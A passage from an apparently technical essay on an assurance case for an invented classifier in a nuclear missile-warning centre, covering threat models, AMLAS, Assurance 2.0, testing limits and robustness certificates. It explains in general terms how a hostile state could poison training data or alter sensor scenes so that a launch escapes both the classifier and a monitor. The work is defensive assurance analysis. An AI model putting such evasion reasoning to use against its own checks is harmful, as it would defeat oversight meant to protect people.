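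The classifier's claim covers all three failures, even if no known adversary seems to want one of them. This follows the reasoning in guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on protecting civil nuclear sites and materials. The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) advises caution before excluding a highly capable adversary only because it seems to lack a motive, and asks officials to document the reasons for every exclusion.

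**Access.** An adversary could interfere at five points. The table gives the assumption that the invented threat model makes about each.

| Point of access | What an adversary could do there | Assumption for the invented classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Observed scene | Change what the satellites see | Possible, within the means of a state with its own missile forces |
| Data links | Alter, delay or read data on its way to the classifier | Can read, cannot alter or delay |
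| Training data | Influence or corrupt the examples | Can influence them through its own launches, cannot change stored files |
| The model itself | Copy it or alter it | Can copy, cannot alter |
| Display | Change what assessors see after scoring | Cannot |

Each "cannot" depends on some other protection, such as encryption or control of the software's supply chain, so the case will need a sub-claim to support it. These dependencies are easy to overlook because different offices check different parts. Kapusta and colleagues describe a penetration-testing team that looks only for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board that checks only mechanical reliability. Both may approve a system that carefully altered input data can fool. For the classifier, a cybersecurity office might regard the observed scene as outside its job, and the satellite engineers might regard deception as a cybersecurity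 problem.

**Knowledge.** The threat model assumes that the adversary knows the classifier's design and has a copy to practise on. It assumes this even if the software is classified, because secrecy is itself a defence. The IAEA says officials should ignore existing defences when they define the threat a site must protect against. Otherwise they might leave out a capable adversary because existing measures would stop it, and an operator might later remove those measures because the official threat no longer called for them. Similarly, if the developers assumed that nobody could obtain a copy of the classifier, one theft would make the claim worthless, and they might not learn of the theft. Cryptographers likewise assume that the enemy knows everything about a cipher except the key.

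Under the threat model, the adversary can work out the live scores by running intercepted data through its copy of the classifier. It cannot observe the assessors, so it has to guess which events they have opened and how they interpreted them. An insider could reveal this, so the case must also support the assumption that the adversary lacks this information.

An adversary's resources include money, equipment, time and the number of attempts it can make. A hostile state could rehearse against a copy of the classifier as often as it liked, but each live attempt would use up resources and might reveal its intentions. The threat model therefore allows unlimited rehearsal and a limited number of live events. The IAEA advises against simply combining the most extreme features of every known adversary, since the combination should be realistic. It also advises including credible capabilities that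 nobody has yet demonstrated, and patient adversaries who plan attacks in stages over long periods. Both additions seem right for a warning model, whose opponent may prepare for years and use what it has learned once.

A threat model written this way describes an adversary rather than listing attacks. The IAEA's guidance separates the two, with attack scenarios derived only afterwards from the adversary's attributes. If the claim covered only a list of known attacks, an opponent with a new one could fool the classifier without making the claim false.

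### Who sets the threat

The program office should not decide how strong an adversary to assume, because it could weaken the assumed adversary until the model passed. Intelligence agencies know most about what foreign forces can do, but deciding how much of that a system must withstand also involves cost and risk.

Civil nuclear security separates these jobs. Under the IAEA's guidance, intelligence, police, military and other bodies first produce a threat assessment, which describes the motives, intentions and capabilities of credible adversaries. An authority chosen by the state then turns this into a design basis threat, the description of the adversary that a site must design its protection against. The authority can adjust the capabilities in that description on policy grounds. Caution about gaps in the intelligence usually raises them, and weighing costs against benefits may lower them.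 Operators can comment, but the authority makes the final decision and is responsible for it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil reactors, publishes an outline of its design basis threats, which are general descriptions of the adversaries against whom operators must defend "with high assurance". For sabotage, *Purpose and scope* in the Code of Federal Regulations lists well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed, with automatic weapons, explosives, and active or passive help from an insider, as well as vehicle bombs on land and water. The last item is "a cyber attack", with no description of the attacker's skill, access or resources. More detail presumably exists in documents that the public cannot see, but the public entry is too short for a warning model's developers to build on.

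The commissioners who vote on the rule can be identified. In *Chairman Klein's Comments on SECY-06-0219*, Klein approved the final rule, subject to edits, and fully supported making cyber attack an explicit element. He also referred to the public comments on the rule and to the NRC's duties under a 2005 act of Congress. A warning model's threat model would be classified, so the public could not comment on it, but a named official could still sign it and record the reasons.

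The analogy fails for the strongest adversaries. The IAEA expects each state to set a threshold of capability above which the state, rather than the plant's operator, has the main responsibility for protection, so a power company need not plan to defeat a foreign army by itself. But a warning system belongs to the state, and its most likely opponent is another nuclear-armed state, so no higher body can take over. If the official leaves a capability out of the threat model, the government still bears that risk, and somebody has to accept it knowingly in the residual-risk statement.

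The IAEA suggests reviewing threat assessments and design basis threats every 12 to 18 months, and sooner if an event significantly changes the threat. The threat assessment for a warning model could reasonably follow the same cycle, though 18 months seems long because research on deceiving learned models moves quickly.

### Credible adversaries and credible environments

"Credible adversary" resembles "credible abnormal environments", the phrase in the Department of Defense's surety standard on inadvertent arming and launch. Under either phrase, engineers don't have to plan for everything imaginable, but someone must judge what counts as credible.

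They limit different things, however. The Department of Energy's glossary entry *Abnormal Environment* defines the term as an environment that the department does not expect to occur during work on nuclear explosives. The Pentagon uses it for one in which a weapon need not stay fully reliable. Under both definitions, the likelihood of a condition such as a fire does not depend on how well engineers have protected the weapon against it, whereas an adversary studies the protection and chooses accordingly.

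A simple comparison shows why this matters. For a design $d$, the expected harm from environments is

$$\sum_e p(e)\,H(d,e),$$

where $p(e)$ is the probability of environment $e$ and $H(d,e)$ the harm it does. If engineers halve the harm from the likeliest fire, they reduce the total. Against an adversary with a set of options $A$, the relevant quantity is closer to

$$\max_{a \in A} H(d,a).$$

If engineers halve the harm from one of the adversary's options, the total harm may not change, because the adversary can switch to another option that is as harmful as the first one was.

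Accidents and deliberate attacks also differ in how abnormal conditions come to be combined. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, acknowledged that credible combinations of abnormal environments posed an additional risk and that the military had not tested them extensively. That gap may be tolerable for accidents, since a fire and a lightning strike seldom coincide by chance, but an adversary would arrange the combination on purpose. For accidents, "credible" mostly means likely enough to plan for, but an attack should count as credible if an adversary is capable of it and possibly willing, even if no one has ever seen the adversary try.

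### "Acceptably safe" or "no worse than today"

Lee and colleagues distinguish absolute claims, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose, from marginal ones, that it is at least as safe as some other system. A President relying on the warning model would want to know whether it is good enough for the job, which is what an absolute claim addresses. Surety rules give no public figure for an acceptable risk of deception, so the writers of the assurance case have to supply and defend one. Otherwise, calling the model "acceptably safe" is as empty as calling it "robust".

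A comparative claim avoids that problem. Assessors can work through the same events with and without the classifier's score, and the results show whether it helps. The comparison also fits the decision, because the government will have some warning system whether or not it adopts the model. The traps are less obvious:

- **The present system may be poor.** Lee and colleagues found that comparative claims often use a baseline without establishing how well assured the baseline itself is. Hart and Goldwater left open whether the 1980 warning system could have handled a real attack amid deliberately false data, and nobody seems to have published an answer since. If the present system is easy to deceive, "no worse" is a low bar.
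- **Small losses add up.** Suppose each new version may miss up to 5 per cent more launches than the one before. After ten versions the miss rate could be 63 per cent higher, although every comparison passed. The comparator should be a fixed system, with a date.
- **A test may be too small to find a difference.** If both systems catch all of 100 simulated launches, either could still have a true miss rate of up to about 3 per cent.
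- **Equal averages can hide unequal risks.** Two assessors make different mistakes on different days. The classifier repeats the same mistake every time it sees the same data, and an opponent can plan around that.

Absolute and comparative limits have different pitfalls, so it makes sense to use both. In the invented case, the limits on suppressed warnings and lost confidence are absolute, because a launch that appears on the screen too late is just as bad even if the old system would also have been late. The limit on false alarms is mainly comparative, because assessors already handle false alarms every day and what matters is how many the classifier adds.

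### The full top claim

With these choices made, the top claim for the invented classifier reads:

> This claim applies for twelve months from acceptance, while trained assessors use version 4.1 of the classifier only to order infrared events on their screens, every event and its sensor data remain available to them, and the sensors and workload stay within the tested limits. Under these conditions, no adversary within the approved threat model will be able to use manipulation to (1) delay an assessor's first look at a real launch until more than 60 seconds after the event reaches the warning centre, (2) cause assessors to report more than one additional harmless event a month as a launch, or any during a declared alert, compared with assessors who see the same events without scores, or (3) cause assessors to dismiss more than 1 per cent of the events on the immediate-review list without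 checking their sensor data. If the sensors or workload leave the tested limits, the software will remove the scores and tell the assessors. The claim lapses if anyone retrains the classifier, changes its role or revises the threat model.

Testing can clearly disprove each limit. If testers who stay within the threat model delay the warning of a realistic simulated launch by 61 seconds, the limit on suppressed warnings is false. To test the limit on false alarms, they need two groups of assessors and enough repetitions to rule out chance, because people differ in what they report. To test the limit on lost confidence, they could show assessors misleading events for weeks and then count how often the assessors dismiss a listed event without checking the data.

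The limit on delay applies to the whole screen, including any backlog that would have built up without the classifier. Otherwise, the program could blame a late warning on a flood of harmless events that the classifier had failed to sort.

The numbers are harder to defend than the structure. A limit of one additional false report a month would allow up to 12 a year. For comparison, Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences held in 1979 to evaluate possibly threatening detections. Whether 12 more reports are tolerable depends on how officers and political leaders would react to each one, so the official who signs the threat model, or someone more senior, should set the limit before testing begins.

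## Building the argument from the top claim down

The top claim for the invented classifier is too broad to check as a whole, so the program has to divide it into narrower claims. It could do this by route of manipulation, stage of development or layer of defence. Each division shows some weaknesses clearly and hides others.

### By route of manipulation

For each of the threat model's five points of access, from the observed scene to the display, the program could claim that an adversary cannot break the limits through it. CASCADE, Mohamad's method for cars, is similar but starts from the assets worth protecting. Either way, each office gets a clear job, and any route that nobody is responsible for is easy to spot.

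This division can miss a combination of routes. Without interference, every real launch scores at least 0.80, and the immediate-review list starts at 0.68. Suppose an adversary can make the classifier underrate a new missile by 0.08, because the only examples available for training came from launches that the adversary staged. Suppose it can also lower the score by 0.10 by changing what the satellites see. For a launch that would otherwise score 0.80, either method alone leaves it on the list, at 0.72 or 0.70, but together they lower it to 0.62 and take it off the list. The offices in charge of training data and sensors could each truthfully report that their own route was safe.

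### By stage of development

The program could instead follow the order in which developers build a model. The best-developed method of this kind is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. It is meant for components that, like the classifier, learn offline from labelled examples. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the original version, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account.

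AMLAS has six stages. At each one, the developers produce evidence and fill in a template for part of the argument, written in Goal Structuring Notation. The process yields 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's emergency braking system. The table gives the main task at each stage and what a hostile state adds to it.

| AMLAS stage | What the developers show | What an adversary adds |
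|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component has a defined role, environment and set of safety requirements | Someone may change the environment on purpose |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets capture the safety requirements | Averages are not enough, so the targets must cover the worst case |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Some examples come from the adversary's own launches |
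| 4. Learning | The type of model and its settings suit the requirements | The adversary may practise on a copy |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its targets on data that its developers have not used | Testers must search for failures as well as sample |
| 6. Deployment | The installed model still meets the requirements, and staff monitor it | The adversary can choose a day when conditions differ from the tests |

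This division helps expose ordinary weaknesses that a security review would probably skip. In the worked example by Paterson and colleagues, a car has to recognise stop signs. The developers turn this into a requirement to detect a sign in 95 per cent of video frames within 80 metres, with a false detection in under 1 per cent of frames. They then turn that into a target for a standard accuracy score, and have to justify each step. Some of the pictures come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so someone has to remove the irrelevant signs. The car's small computer needs a compressed version of the model, so someone has to repeat the tests on that version.

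AMLAS covers deception in much less detail. Paterson and colleagues use "robustness" to mean that the model copes with natural variation such as rain, fog, glare and damaged signs. They recommend an "adversarial mindset" when choosing verification data, but their examples are difficult driving conditions, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. Mohamad warns engineers to take care when applying safety methods to security, and AMLAS seems a good example of why.

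The method also assumes that a wider safety process has found the right requirements, and Paterson and colleagues say that developers must combine it with guidance on the whole system. On its own, the method leaves out a lot for a warning model, because most of the harm depends on what assessors do with the scores. The closest published use may be a wildfire alert system, whose case centres on two hazards, missing a real emergency and reporting a false one. These correspond to two of the classifier's three failures, but not to the third, the slow loss of confidence.

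### By layer of defence

The program could also divide the claim by line of defense. The first subclaim is that the model withstands the manipulation. The second is that if it does not, other software or sensors reveal the error. The third is that if they do not, the assessors' procedure keeps the error from doing harm. Unlike the other two divisions, this one requires whoever writes the case to consider what happens after the model fails. It also fits the surety requirement for two independent measures, which the program has adopted by analogy.

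Writing down the layers shows when each one acts. For example, radar reports come minutes after the satellite detection, so they can help officers later but cannot help the program meet the 60-second limit on an assessor's first look.

Dividing the argument by layer reveals little about where weaknesses come from, and two layers that look separate on a diagram may have the same origin. No single division seems good enough, so the invented case combines the divisions. Its main branches follow the layers, and further branches for requirements, training data and change control come from the life cycle. The five routes serve as a checklist for every branch.

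### Making each step explicit

Whichever division the authors choose, they need a reason to think that the parts add up to the whole. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter form of Claims, Arguments, Evidence for this purpose. They say that existing assurance cases have floundered on systems driven by machine learning and on security. Under their method authors may use only five kinds of step, called building blocks:

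- **Concretion** replaces a vague claim with a precise one. "The classifier resists manipulation" becomes "no manipulation within the threat model brings a real launch below 0.68".
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another that can stand in for it, such as a test copy for the installed software.
- **Decomposition** divides a claim into parts, such as one for each route.
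- **Calculation** derives a value in one claim from values in others.
- **Evidence incorporation** moves from an item of evidence to a claim about what it shows.

The last block is easy to get wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a report that a system passed some number of tests. Almost any system will eventually pass that many if nobody counts the failures along the way, so the claim should be that it passed them in succession and failed no others.

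A step also needs a side-claim when its sub-claims alone don't establish the claim above them. Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be deductive, meaning that the claim must be true if the sub-claims and side-claim are all true. When a deductive step isn't possible, the case's writers may use an inductive one, in which the sub-claims only make the claim likely, but they have to acknowledge the gap. In early drafts, they can fill it with an unsupported placeholder side-claim, which keeps the omission visible.

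In the division by route, for example, the claim is that no manipulation brings a real launch below 0.68, and the sub-claims are that none does so through the scene and none does so through the training data. Other protections are supposed to close the remaining routes. This step is deductive only with an added side-claim that the list of routes is complete and that, if the claim holds for each route separately, it holds for all of them together. The example of 0.62 shows that the second part is false, but if nobody had written it down, the step would look like common sense.

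The example is a defeater, and under Assurance 2.0 no known defeater may remain unanswered. The authors can show that it is mistaken, or they can change the system or the argument. Here they could replace the decomposition with a calculation. If $s$ is the lowest score of a real launch without interference, $\delta_1$ the largest drop through the scene, $\delta_2$ the largest drop through training and $t$ the threshold, the case needs

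$$s - \delta_1 - \delta_2 \ge t.$$

With $s = 0.80$, $\delta_1 = 0.10$ and $t = 0.68$, the drop through training can be at most 0.02. If training were the only route, the limit would be 0.12. The calculation relies on the side-claim that the combined drop is no larger than the sum of the two separate drops. This side-claim also needs evidence, since a model that has learned from misleading examples may be easier to mislead again.

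Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that some doubts will always remain, even after every known defeater has been answered. They accept these doubts if the case's authors know about them, have examined them and have made a conscious decision about each, but they rule out any credible doubt that would change the conclusion. How hard anyone has looked for defeaters is a separate question for independent reviewers.

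Lee and colleagues argue that developers discover much of what an AI system does only by testing it, so its assurance has to include statistical and other non-deductive reasoning. This is a reasonable objection to a strictly deductive argument. A deductive structure only moves the uncertainty into the premises, and a tree of valid steps can look like a proof even when one of its premises is a guess. The stricter form still seems better for a warning model because someone has to identify each premise, but readers should examine the premises before the structure.

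### The argument in outline

The outline below gives the whole argument for the invented classifier, and the evidence in it is also invented. "Supported" means reviewers have accepted evidence for the claim. "Conditional" means the claim holds only if something else does, and the outline names that condition when the claim depends on it directly. "Unsupported" means no adequate evidence exists yet. A claim can be no better supported than its weakest sub-claim.

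- C1. Top claim: no adversary within the approved threat model can use manipulation to push the system past any of the three limits. *Unsupported.*
  - C2. Requirements: if C5, C8, C15, C20 and C23 are true, the system stays within the limits (side-claim). *Unsupported.*
    - C3. The program has listed every route by which the adversary could affect assessors through the classifier. *Unsupported.*
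    - C4. The four assessors on duty can give 12 events a first look within a minute. *Supported* by timed trials.
  - C5. Training data: influence over the training data lowers the score of a real launch by at most 0.02. *Unsupported.*
    - C6. Nobody has tampered with the stored files. *Supported* by records and file checks.
    - C7. The adversary's own launches have not taught the classifier to underrate any of its missiles by more than 0.02. *Unsupported.*
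  - C8. Model behaviour: every real launch scores at least 0.68, and no more than 12 events join the immediate-review list in any minute. *Unsupported.*
    - C9. With no interference of any kind, every real launch scores at least 0.80. *Conditional* on its resembling launches in the test set.
    - C10. Changes to the observed scene lower that score by at most 0.10. *Unsupported.*
      - C11. Adaptive tests in the laboratory found no larger drop. *Supported* by the test report.
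      - C12. The laboratory result also holds for real scenes (side-claim). *Unsupported.*
    - C13. The installed software gives the same scores as the copy that the testers used. *Supported* by repeated tests on the installed system.
    - C14. The adversary cannot cause more than 12 launch-like events in a minute. *Conditional* on an intelligence estimate.
  - C15. Sensor confirmation: measures independent of the classifier reveal its errors. *Unsupported.*
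    - C16. Assessors can open the sensor data for every event, whatever its score. *Supported* by the design and its test logs.
    - C17. Radar reports reach assessors by a separate route. *Conditional* on a radar seeing the missile.
    - C18. A monitor, which is separate software that checks sensors and workload, removes the scores when either leaves the tested limits. *Conditional* on the limits being tight enough.
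    - C19. No single cause can defeat both the classifier and these measures (side-claim). *Unsupported.*
  - C20. Operator use: misleading scores do not push assessors past the limits on false reports and unchecked dismissals. *Conditional.*
    - C21. Assessors stayed within both limits in trials lasting several weeks. *Supported* by the trial records.
    - C22. Assessors behave on duty, including during an alert, as they did in the trials (side-claim). *Conditional* on training and supervision.
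  - C23. Change control: nobody can change the classifier, its data or its role without ending the approval. *Conditional.*
    - C24. The display blocks scores from any version that lacks a current approval. *Supported* by tests.
    - C25. The adversary cannot alter the data links, installed software or display, or watch the assessors at work. *Conditional* on evidence from the offices responsible for cybersecurity and personnel security.

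C8 also needs the limit on training influence in C5, so the outline is not quite a tree. The limit on delay could hold without C15 if the classifier never failed, but the program requires a second measure anyway. Change control has its own branch because, as Kapusta and colleagues argue, a system stays assured only as long as somebody maintains its assurance.

Of the 17 claims that have no sub-claims, reviewers accept 7, another 6 depend on conditions, and 4 lack adequate support. The top claim needs all 17, so the case does not yet establish it. The 7 accepted claims cover matters that engineers have long known how to check, such as file records and timed trials. Any of the 4 without adequate support could be false even if every test report is correct.

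Of those four, the claim about the adversary's own launches (C7) is probably the easiest to improve. The developers could retrain the classifier without that country's launches and see how much its scores for those launches change. That would give a rough idea of their influence, but it could not reveal what the adversary had chosen not to show. The other three are harder to improve and would appear in almost any assurance case for a warning model.

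### Is the list of routes complete?

Engineers can argue that the list is complete in several ways. Collecting every known attack is the weakest, and starting from the software is better. The assessor sees $d(f_\theta(x))$, where $x$ is the input data, $f_\theta$ is the model with its learned parameters $\theta$, and $d$ is how the output is displayed. An adversary who changes the result must have changed $x$, $f_\theta$ or $d$. The scene and the data links determine $x$, the training data and any tampering with the model determine $f_\theta$, and the display determines $d$. The five points of access therefore cover every way to change what is on the screen, which is as close to a deductive argument as this part of the case is likely to get.

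The limit on lost confidence does not cover an adversary who damages the assessors' confidence only by convincing them that it can fool the classifier. The wording of the top claim lets the program leave this out because the case's definition of manipulation excludes it. But the harm would be the same, so the limit may reassure the official who signs the case more than it should.

Another way to get a complete list is to divide the possibilities into one category and everything else. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through an example about the misuse of AI for hacking. Its top claim, that deploying the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, rests on two others: that the system would give attackers no added help with conventional cyber attacks, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. If "novel" means everything that is not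 conventional, the two claims cover every attack, but the second is hard to support because it includes attacks nobody has thought of. A claim that "no other route exists" would be complete in the same way and just as hard to support.

C3 seems unlikely ever to be fully supported, because designers can miss hazards even when nobody is trying to hide them. Lee and colleagues note that traditional safety cases rely on engineers having analysed all the hazards before the system enters service. Paterson and colleagues report that an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, developed with AMLAS, turned out in use to have hazards its designers had not identified. In one, the software classified the sample correctly but did not mark enough of the tissue. The program might therefore do better to narrow C3 to the routes on the list and hand the rest to whoever accepts the residual risk.

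### One cause, two layers

The argument for layers depends on their failing independently. If a randomly chosen manipulation attempt has a one in ten chance of fooling the classifier and an independent one in ten chance of getting past the monitor, it has a one in 100 chance of succeeding.

Now suppose that the developers built both from the same archive of past launches, and that the archive contains no good examples of one kind of launch. The classifier gives such a launch a low score because it resembles nothing the classifier learned to call a launch. The monitor raises no objection, because the developers set its limits from the same archive and nothing about the event falls outside them. If this gap accounts for half of the classifier's failures, and the monitor misses all of those, the combined rate is

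$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.055,$$

which is more than five times the figure for independent layers.

The gap could extend to the assessors if instructors train them on simulated events drawn from the same archive. An assessor who opens the sensor data may then see nothing wrong either. The officers in 1979 and 1980 could check their screens against the satellites and radars, because the false displays came from computer and communications faults that had not affected the sensors. Here the cause lies in what everyone has learned to expect, so it affects every layer that relies on the archive.

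Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues warn in *Safety Justification Frameworks* that software defects in a nuclear plant's digital instrumentation and control systems can defeat both redundancy and defence in depth. Nuclear engineers call this common-cause failure. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) therefore treat sub-claims differently according to how independent and diverse they are.

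Against an adversary, though, even true independence isn't enough. Let $A$ be the set of things the adversary can do, $F_1$ those that fool the classifier and $F_2$ those that get past the monitor. The case needs the overlap to be empty:

$$A \cap F_1 \cap F_2 = \varnothing.$$

If the adversary has 10,000 options, and the classifier and the monitor each fail independently on one in ten, about 100 options defeat both. A randomly chosen option would rarely be one of them, but an adversary that can rehearse without limit needs to find only one. It would be prudent to assume that the adversary has copies of both the classifier and the monitor.

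In this setting, C19 is a claim about the overlap between actions that fool the classifier and actions that get past the monitor, and the program can support it only by looking for that overlap. Testers would have to attack both layers at once, because having one team fool the classifier and another get past the monitor would show little about whether a single action can do both. The program could also reduce the overlap by design, for example by basing the monitor's limits on the physics of rocket motors rather than on the archive. Radar is a stronger check for the same reason, but it is slower.

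### From the laboratory to the real scene

Claim C11 is that laboratory testers found no way to lower a score by more than 0.10. The case depends on C10, which is about satellites observing real launches that a hostile state has tried to disguise. The step from C11 to C10 is a substitution, and its side-claim, C12, has no support.

The laboratory testers may have altered recorded data on a computer, whereas an adversary would have to change something physical, which the sensor would then turn into data. Let $T$ be the set of altered inputs that the laboratory work covers and $S$ the set that the adversary can produce at the real sensor. Even a perfect laboratory result carries over to the real sensor only if $S$ lies entirely inside $T$.

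$T$ is usually defined as all changes to the data smaller than some amount. This is precise, but it doesn't match very well what an adversary can do. It includes tiny alterations that no physical action could produce, which only makes the test stricter than necessary. It also leaves out the dangerous changes, which are large in the data but easy to bring about. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that guarantees about small changes can lose the real-world meaning on which safety depends.

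In AMLAS, the verification argument includes claims that the test platform sufficiently represents the operational one and that any mathematical model sufficiently represents both the component and its environment. The stop-sign example shows one way to support such claims: a tool measures how much simulated fog the detector can tolerate, and the developers compare that with the thickest fog they expect in normal operation. This works because people have measured fog. No comparable record exists of how a state might disguise a launch, so developers would have to rely on an intelligence estimate of the most severe disguise they should expect, and an adversary has a strong incentive to make that estimate wrong.

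The program could narrow the gap by recording its own country's missile tests with the real satellites and checking whether the laboratory would have predicted the scores. That would test the simulation of ordinary launches of known missiles, but it would provide much less evidence about foreign missiles, and less still about disguised ones. C12 might therefore reasonably move from unsupported to conditional, but it is hard to see how it could go further.

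### Moving the weight off the model

Three of the four unsupported claims, C3, C7 and C12, have to hold for the classifier to withstand manipulation. The program could spend years trying to support them, or it could redesign the system so that the limit on delay no longer depends on them.

The classifier's scores can cause a late first look only when events arrive in a burst. The Space Force's 6,500 events a month average about one every seven minutes, and four assessors who each need 20 seconds for a first look can deal with 12 events in a minute. If no more than 12 arrive at once, the assessors will reach all of them within 60 seconds in any order. An adversary might arrange a larger burst.

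Suppose a simpler display cuts a first look to six seconds. The same four assessors could then deal with 40 events in a minute. The argument for the limit on delay would need only three claims: every event reaches the screen, an assessor can take a first look in six seconds, and no more than 40 events of any kind arrive in a minute. Trials can settle the first two, but the third depends on intelligence. It is also more demanding than the old C14, because an adversary can probably create events of any kind more easily than events that look like launches.

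In the original argument, the limit on delay rests on an unsupported claim that nobody can fool the classifier by more than a stated amount. In the revised argument, the limit holds for bursts up to a stated size, even if the classifier is completely fooled. It also fails more gradually. If 60 events arrive together and the real launch comes last in the order, it gets its first look after 84 seconds, 24 seconds late. With the old display, a launch pushed to the bottom of the same list would wait 4 minutes and 40 seconds.

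Even after the redesign, the limits on false reports and unchecked dismissals depend on how people react to misleading scores, so C20 and its conditions remain. The redesign also exposes a gap in the top claim, which limits how late assessors may first look at a real launch but not how often they look at one and dismiss it. An assessor with six seconds and a low score on the screen may dismiss a real launch, and if the assessors learned from the same archive as the classifier, the two again share a cause of error. The developers of the case should return to the top claim and add a fourth limit, on real launches that assessors see and wrongly dismiss. AMLAS provides for this kind of return to earlier stages.

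A reviewer could also fairly ask why a centre that can look at everything within a minute needs the classifier. It would still help in a natural burst, when nobody is interfering, by bringing a real launch to the top of the list within a few seconds. The official who decides should weigh this modest benefit against the remaining risks, not against the larger benefit the program first promised.

The revised argument also holds only while four assessors are on duty. If the classifier performs well for a year, someone may suggest cutting the number to two. The capacity for first looks would then fall from 40 events a minute to 20. In larger bursts, the limit on delay would again depend on the classifier's resistance to manipulation, which the program would by then have stopped trying to establish. Change control therefore has to cover the number of assessors on duty as well as the software.

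## Evidence and what each kind can support

The argument outlined for the invented classifier ends in 17 claims that have no sub-claims, so each needs its own evidence. The claims need different kinds of evidence, because checking that nobody has altered the training files doesn't show how assessors will behave during an alert. In *Breaking and Fixing Autonomous Cyber-Physical Tactical Systems*, a set of slides from the US Naval Research Laboratory, Bharadwaj suggests a simple division for military machine learning, in which engineers prove safety "by logical arguments" and establish reliability "by statistical metrics". Bharadwaj puts resistance to an adversary on the statistical side. That seems wrong for a warning model, although existing proofs aren't sufficient either.

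### Ordinary testing

In ordinary testing, testers run the classifier on events whose true nature they know and count the errors. If they find none, the limit of about $3/n$ that made testing impractical for weapons applies here too. It comes from a short calculation. If the true error rate were $p$, the chance of a clean run of $n$ independent trials would be $(1-p)^n$. At 95 per cent confidence, testers can rule out any $p$ that makes this chance smaller than 0.05. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for a small $p$ gives the upper bound

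$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

An error-free run over 120,000 events therefore puts the error rate below 0.000025, or one in 40,000. Putting it below one in a billion would require three billion error-free trials, which would take more than 38,000 years to collect at the Space Force's rate of events.

The figure of 120,000 also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. At the Space Force's proportion, only about 92 of the 120,000 would be launches, so the same clean run limits the rate of missed launches to about 3.3 per cent. The developers could add 6,000 simulated launches and bring that limit down to 0.05 per cent, but the new limit would apply to launches in the simulator. Singh (2026) points out in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that correlated frames are not additional independent trials, so using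 many frames of each launch doesn't help. Thirty frames from each of 92 launches are still only 92 trials, and dividing 3 by all 2,760 frames would give a limit thirty times too low.

A single error raises the bound only from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. But if the developers retrain the classifier to remove the error and then run the same events again, a clean result means little, because the classifier has learned from the test. The count has to start again with fresh events.

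Comparisons need even more data. The top claim allows assessors who see the scores to make at most one more false report a month than assessors who don't. If assessors without scores average two false reports a month, and the counts vary like those of rare, independent events, testers would need roughly 40 months of duty from each group to tell an average of two from an average of three with reasonable confidence. Singh gives a similar example from experiments with simulated robots, where ruling out a failure rate one percentage point above a reference rate of 45 per cent would take about 23,000 trials, but the budget was 40 trials.

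Claim C21 is a weak point in the outline because it rests on trials that lasted only several weeks. Those trials can show that assessors stayed within the limit during those weeks, but they provide little evidence about the long-run rate. Testers could pack more events into each simulated shift, but assessors may behave differently on a busier shift. Kapusta and colleagues warn that testing an AI system can require more data than anyone can feasibly collect, and that is probably true here.

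Ordinary testing can therefore support a weaker version of C9, that without interference the classifier seldom underrates launches like those in the archive. It can't support the word "every" in C9 or extend the claim to cases where an opponent interferes. The $3/n$ bound assumes that future events come from the same source as the test events, but an opponent can choose events that almost never occur in normal operation.

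### Robustness certificates

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a model's output does not change within a defined set of input changes, so it covers the worst case in that set rather than an average. For large models the main method is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to thousands of copies of an input, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. Because the noise is large, a small deliberate change to the input tends not to alter that answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the version of the guarantee that most later work uses.

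With two possible answers, the guarantee reaches as far as the radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a fraction $p$ of a bell curve lies. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and $R$ is about 0.58. The radius applies to the whole image, with a change measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. On the usual scale of 255 brightness levels, a radius of 0.58 covers changing one pixel by 148 levels, or 100 pixels by about 15 levels each.

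A change $\delta$ to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all models that give the same answer on a fraction $p$ of the original cloud, that fraction falls furthest for a model with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. For that model it falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|$ is less than $R$. The fraction falls no further for any other model, so the guarantee holds without any assumption about how the model works.

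For the classifier, the two answers could be "on the immediate-review list" and "off it". If 99 per cent of the noisy copies of a launch score at least 0.68, no change smaller than 0.58 can take the launch off the list. A certificate for C10, which limits the drop in the score itself, would cover only much smaller changes. Cohen and colleagues cite a related result for averages, under which a change of size $r$ cannot bring an average score $s$ below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(s) - r/\sigma)$. With the same noise, this guarantees that an average of 0.80 stays above 0.70 only for changes smaller than about 0.08, or two brightness levels in each of 100 pixels. The program would probably do better to certify that a launch stays on the list than to certify its score.

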